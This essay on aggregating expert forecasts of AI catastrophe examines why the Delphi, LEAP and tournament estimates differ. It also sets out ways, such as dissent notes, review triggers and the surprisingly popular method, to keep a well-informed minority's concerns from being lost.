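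The financial threshold may matter even more than the number of deaths. LEAP's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and keep rising, even with slow AI progress. At that rate, the combined losses would pass $100 billion within four years, though AI would not be responsible for all of them. At least some Delphi experts seem to have added up several years of losses. They could do so because MIT FutureTech asked how likely each "level of harm" was without requiring the harm to come from a single event.

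The threshold can't easily explain why the Delphi figure is higher than 16%. LEAP's question would also count a single event that kills a million people or costs $100 billion, and it covers every kind of AI risk instead of just one, so LEAP's figure should be higher if the two panels had the same beliefs. The Delphi experts may have been thinking of losses that build up over years, or of harms that LEAP didn't count, such as a total surveillance state.

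**The panel** also affects the forecast. On the same question about 2030, the tournament's AI experts gave a probability 35 times as high as the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the Delphi experts were not forecasters with a record of accuracy. However, LEAP's figures for 2030 fall on either side of the tournament AI experts' 0.35%, so expert panels can give broadly similar answers when the threshold is the same.

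The question format could account for much of the remaining difference. The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians, and in AI Impacts' surveys the medians were much lower than the means. Spreading points over five levels may also have raised the Delphi figure. The "1 in X" experiment suggests that any of these percentages might have been lower in another format.

The 21.5% also assumes business as usual, whereas LEAP's forecasters had to account for what governments and companies would actually do. A fair comparison for their forecasts is probably a figure between 21.5% and 12%, the Delphi experts' estimate with pragmatic mitigations.

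Separating these causes would take a new survey that asks the same people for the chances of an AI event killing 50 people, a million people and a tenth of humanity by the same date. A random half could answer three yes-or-no questions, while the other half divides 100 points among the ranges those thresholds define. Including both superforecasters and AI specialists in each half would show how much of the gap comes from who answers and how much from how they are asked.

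## Keeping minority concerns in the result

Almost every method described so far can lose a minority concern, meaning a risk that a small part of a group rates far higher than the rest do. The median stays the same however high those few people rate the risk, a majority vote goes against them, and herding between Delphi rounds can pull their ratings toward everyone else's. How much this matters, and what to do about it, depends on why those few people are worried.

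| Why only a few people rate the risk highly | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They know something the others don't | An engineer has seen an AI system fail an unpublished safety test | Give everyone the information, then ask again |
| They have different values | One panellist thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than a million deaths | Publish a ranking for each set of values, or give each camp a share of the list |
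| The harm would fall on few people | A medical tool misjudges patients from one ethnic group | Report the risk to the worst-affected people beside the total |

Suppose 99 experts on a panel of 100 put a risk at 1%. The other member, an engineer, would have said the same but knows of a failed test. That failure is 20 times as likely if the danger is real, so the engineer says 17%. The panel's mean is 1.16% and its median is 1%. If the test is sound, everyone should say 17%, and none of the usual averages is close to that figure.

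Sharing information won't settle a difference in values. Two people can agree on every fact about a dictatorship and still disagree about how many deaths would be equally bad.

Harm that falls on few people can be hard to see in a total. A risk that gives each of 1,000 people a 50% chance of dying has 500 expected deaths, the same as one that gives each of 10 million people a 1 in 20,000 chance, but many people would want to deal with the first one sooner. One participant in the MIT and Queensland study gave the example of some formulas that overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants.

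The people at risk may also be missing from the panel. Of the 211 experts in that study who gave their region, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. No aggregation rule can make up for the absence of people who weren't on the panel, so organisers need to recruit them or run a separate panel.

### How discussion hides what one person knows

Groups are surprisingly bad at sharing information. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups, every student read everything about the candidates. In others, each student read only part of it, although the four together had it all. This is how one version divided the facts about A and B:

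| | Good points each student read | Bad points each student read | Good points the group had | Bad points the group had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A won in 83% of the groups where everyone had read everything, but in only 18% of the groups with divided information. Yet the researchers had warned all the students that their colleagues might have different information. In the version shown above, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Students in the groups with divided information also remembered more good points about the winner afterwards, most of which they had all read beforehand.

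Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to recall and repeat points that favour the option they already prefer.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more if their members disagreed at the start, but found no sign of this. Having an ally seemed to help. The seven groups that chose A despite having divided information all happened to include at least two students who already favoured A. In the 25 groups that started with three students against one, the lone student's candidate never won.

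Later studies had similar results. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of decisions depended only on how much unshared information groups discussed, and not on how much they discussed what everyone already knew.

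Experts may overlook less information than students who have just read a fact sheet, because they often know which of their facts are unusual. But *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups also overlook less when they believe a task has a demonstrably correct answer, and a panel on AI catastrophes may not believe its task has one.

Before any discussion, a chair can ask each panellist to write down one relevant fact that most of the others probably don't know, and then start the meeting with those facts. Confidential information is harder to share. Only 9 of the 227 MIT and Queensland experts who named their type of organisation worked at a frontier AI company. They were perhaps the most likely to have seen unpublished test results and the least free to discuss them. A trusted outsider could read such results and tell the panel roughly how far to move its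 estimate.

### How a climate report lost its extremes

A report can lose a concern if its authors include only what they all agree on. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made this criticism of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, in *The Limits of Consensus*.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range left out the possibility of faster ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica, because the available models could not capture it. Yet rapid ice loss had already affected sea levels, and West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise them by about 5 metres. The range was also narrower than the previous report's and had a lower upper limit, so policymakers could easily have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried.

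The full chapters did explain what was missing. Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that such caveats were often cryptic or absent in the short summaries that policymakers read, and that the published numbers then became anchors.

They compared this with the history of the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out chemical reactions most researchers had discounted. A few scientists were concerned about those reactions, but official assessments played down the uncertainty. In 1985 researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned out to explain it.

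*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in the same journal, called several of these statements misleading and rejected the idea that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The 2007 summary did mention that ice sheets might contribute more. The IPCC may have left this extra contribution out of its range only because nobody could model it, but a reader who saw only the range would still have been misled. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions, and did not rule out about 2 metres.

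Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested asking experts for estimates where models fail, and commissioning short reports on particular dangers, perhaps from competing teams. A group ranking AI risks could adopt the second idea with little effort by having two or three people write up the worst plausible case without needing anyone else to agree.

### A concern that did not fit the scale

A concern can also disappear because the questionnaire has no place for it. This happened to AI welfare in the MIT and Queensland study. Its severity rubric did not cover harm to AI systems, and its lists of potentially vulnerable people, organisations and industries did not include AI systems.

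Forty-eight of the 272 experts claimed expertise in AI welfare, and the published comments suggest that people were thinking of very different harms. One commenter was more than 99.999% sure there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, they might suffer far more than all the animals ever kept in factory farms. Another expected harm mainly from people who wrongly believe that AI systems have welfare and so make bad decisions. A third listed the neglect of AI welfare among their top three concerns and called it a possible "profound moral catastrophe".

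The expert who held the first of these views put the chance of AI suffering at about one in a million, so adding a column for it would not have been enough to capture that view. If such suffering counted as catastrophic (level 5) and everything else as negligible (level 1), the mean severity would be 1.000004, which is practically the same as negligible, however bad the suffering would be. A group might reasonably decide not to act on a one-in-a-million guess that nobody can check, but it should make that decision knowingly.

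The study's headline claim that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe includes AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warn against reading much into its low scores, so limiting the claim to the other 23 risks would have been safer. They add that their survey probably undercounts harm to animals, which the rubric did not directly cover either.

Organisers could split the entry into harm to AI systems and harm to people from mistaken beliefs about those systems. They could also ask experts after each rating whether the scale let them express their main concern. If many say no, the score needs a warning beside it.

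### Publishing the disagreement

The simplest way to protect minority concerns is to publish the full range of answers and the reasons for them. The main severity chart in the MIT and Queensland study shows only averages, which can hide a worried minority. Saeri and colleagues write that experts disagreed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was, so adding a plot of individual answers would be useful.

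They also published three to five comments on each risk. One criterion for choosing a comment was that it reflect a pattern across several experts. This makes sense for summarising the panel's views, but it makes an argument that only one person thought of less likely to be included. Reserving one extra slot per risk for the best unusual argument would help keep such arguments in the result.

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue. Participants rate an option's desirability and feasibility separately, so organisers can see whether they disagree about values or about facts. A risk panel could do the same by asking separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be.

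Written dissents let people disagree in their own words. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, allows them. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), contributors should try to reach consensus, but the report can note dissenting views if they can't. The report should also explain where and why experts disagree.

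In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points". The writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto a sentence. An advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or government, so none of them has to endorse every sentence.

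The report mostly handles disagreement by describing both sides. On jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Readers don't learn how many experts hold each view.

A dissent procedure can't help with a topic that the report doesn't cover. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI and drops several subjects that the 2025 edition covered, including bias, privacy and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues intend other bodies, such as a new United Nations scientific panel, to cover these broader concerns. But environmental harm was one of the five risks that the MIT and Queensland experts thought had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with mitigations.

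For the United Nations panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) combines notes of dissent with a voting rule. An advisory council could change the report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. On a council of 30, 20 members could delete a sentence that the other 10 considered vital. A dissent note would at least keep the sentence in print. The note should appear in the summary, since the climate case suggests that few policymakers will look for it in a chapter.

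### Reserved places and review triggers

A group can also reserve a place on its shortlist for a minority concern. It might fill four of five places by mean rating and give the fifth to the remaining risk with the highest mean rating among the tenth of raters most worried about it. Suppose 50 experts rate two risks from 1 to 5. Everyone gives risk D a 3, while 45 people give risk C a 2 and the other five give it a 5. D has the higher overall mean (3.0 versus 2.3), but C gets the reserved place.

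Proportional voting would not protect C, because a tenth of the panel is too small to earn one of the five places. Five friends could capture a reserved place by agreeing to exaggerate. A reserved place also uses up a fifth of the list, even if the concern turns out to be unjustified.

A review trigger costs less. If a set share of experts rate a risk as catastrophic, the organisers ask them for their reasons, have an outsider check the facts, and let the whole panel rate the risk again. The threshold needs some care. Suppose each expert has an independent 5% chance of rating a harmless risk as catastrophic by mistake. This is how often a harmless risk would trigger a review:

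| Raters | Share needed | People needed | Chance of a needless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 56% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 3% |
| 34 | 10% | 4 | 9% |
| 163 | 10% | 17 | Under 1% |

The last two rows use the smallest and largest panels in the MIT and Queensland study. At the same percentage, the small panel would have far more needless reviews. The real figures could be higher for any panel, because one alarming article might mislead many experts at once.

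Triggers based on numbers will not help a panellist who is the only one with a piece of information, so any panellist should also be able to start a review by producing evidence that somebody else can check.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way for a group to choose a well-informed minority's answer over the majority's. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The group then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

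The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predict.

The same thing could happen on a risk panel. Suppose experts say which of two risks, A or B, is worse, and A is much more famous. If A is worse, 90% will say so. If B is worse, 60% will still say A, because only 40% have evidence that points to B. The experts know these percentages and initially think A and B are equally likely to be worse.

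An expert whose own evidence points to A now thinks there is a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance that A is worse. This expert predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the panel will say A. An expert whose evidence points to B thinks there is only a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% chance that A is worse, and predicts 66%. Averaging over the panel gives:

| | Share who say A | Average prediction | Majority's choice | Surprisingly popular answer |
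|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse | 90% | 76.8% | A | A |
| B is worse | 60% | 73.2% | A | B |

The majority chooses A in both cases, while the surprisingly popular answer is right in both.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions and found that it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In another test, art professionals guessed the prices of artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive art is rare, and a majority vote in effect counted that shared knowledge once per person. The method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a high price.

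Votes on AI catastrophes may have the same problem, because everyone also knows that catastrophes are rare. Another attraction of the method is that it works on questions whose answers may never be known. But it needs people who can predict how opinion would divide, which is difficult on a panel of volunteers. Suppose 10% of AI experts hold some alarming view and everyone predicts 10%, but those experts make up 25% of the panel because they were more likely to volunteer. Their view will be surprisingly popular even if they have no special knowledge.

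Organisers would have to use the method in the first round of a Delphi study, because after that everyone has seen how the panel divided. A participant could cheat by predicting very few votes for their favourite answer. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions. The method can't settle differences in values, since it works by finding the answer that best fits the evidence.

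### When a minority deserves extra weight

A good argument against protecting every minority concern is that most unusual judgements are probably mistakes. If five experts in a hundred are alarmed about a risk by mistake and one is alarmed because of sound private evidence, acting on all six alarms means being wrong five times out of six. With 100 raters and an independent 5% error rate, there is also a 99.4% chance that at least one person will mistakenly call any given harmless risk catastrophic. If one such rating were enough to make a risk a priority, nearly every risk would be on the list and it would be useless.

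This is a strong reason not to put every dissenter's concern on the list, but a much weaker reason not to review each one. Suppose a review costs $50,000 and finding a real danger early saves $1 million. The review is worth paying for if the chance that the concern is justified is above 5%, and one in six is about 17%.

Dissenters should need evidence to get more than a hearing. Confidence is a poor substitute, because in the Philadelphia example people who gave the wrong answer were about as confident as those who gave the right one. Better grounds include a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions, agreement between people who used separate sources, or a prediction that comes true within months. A specific answer to the majority's main argument also deserves some weight, because it shows that the dissenters have considered that argument.

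The best evidence is evidence the rest of the panel can check, but even partly reliable evidence can justify a large change. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that the engineer's failed test was sound, and that otherwise it gives no information about the risk. The panel's estimate should then be 0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 6%. That is well below the engineer's 17% but almost six times the panel's original 1%. Running the test again would show which of those two figures is closer.
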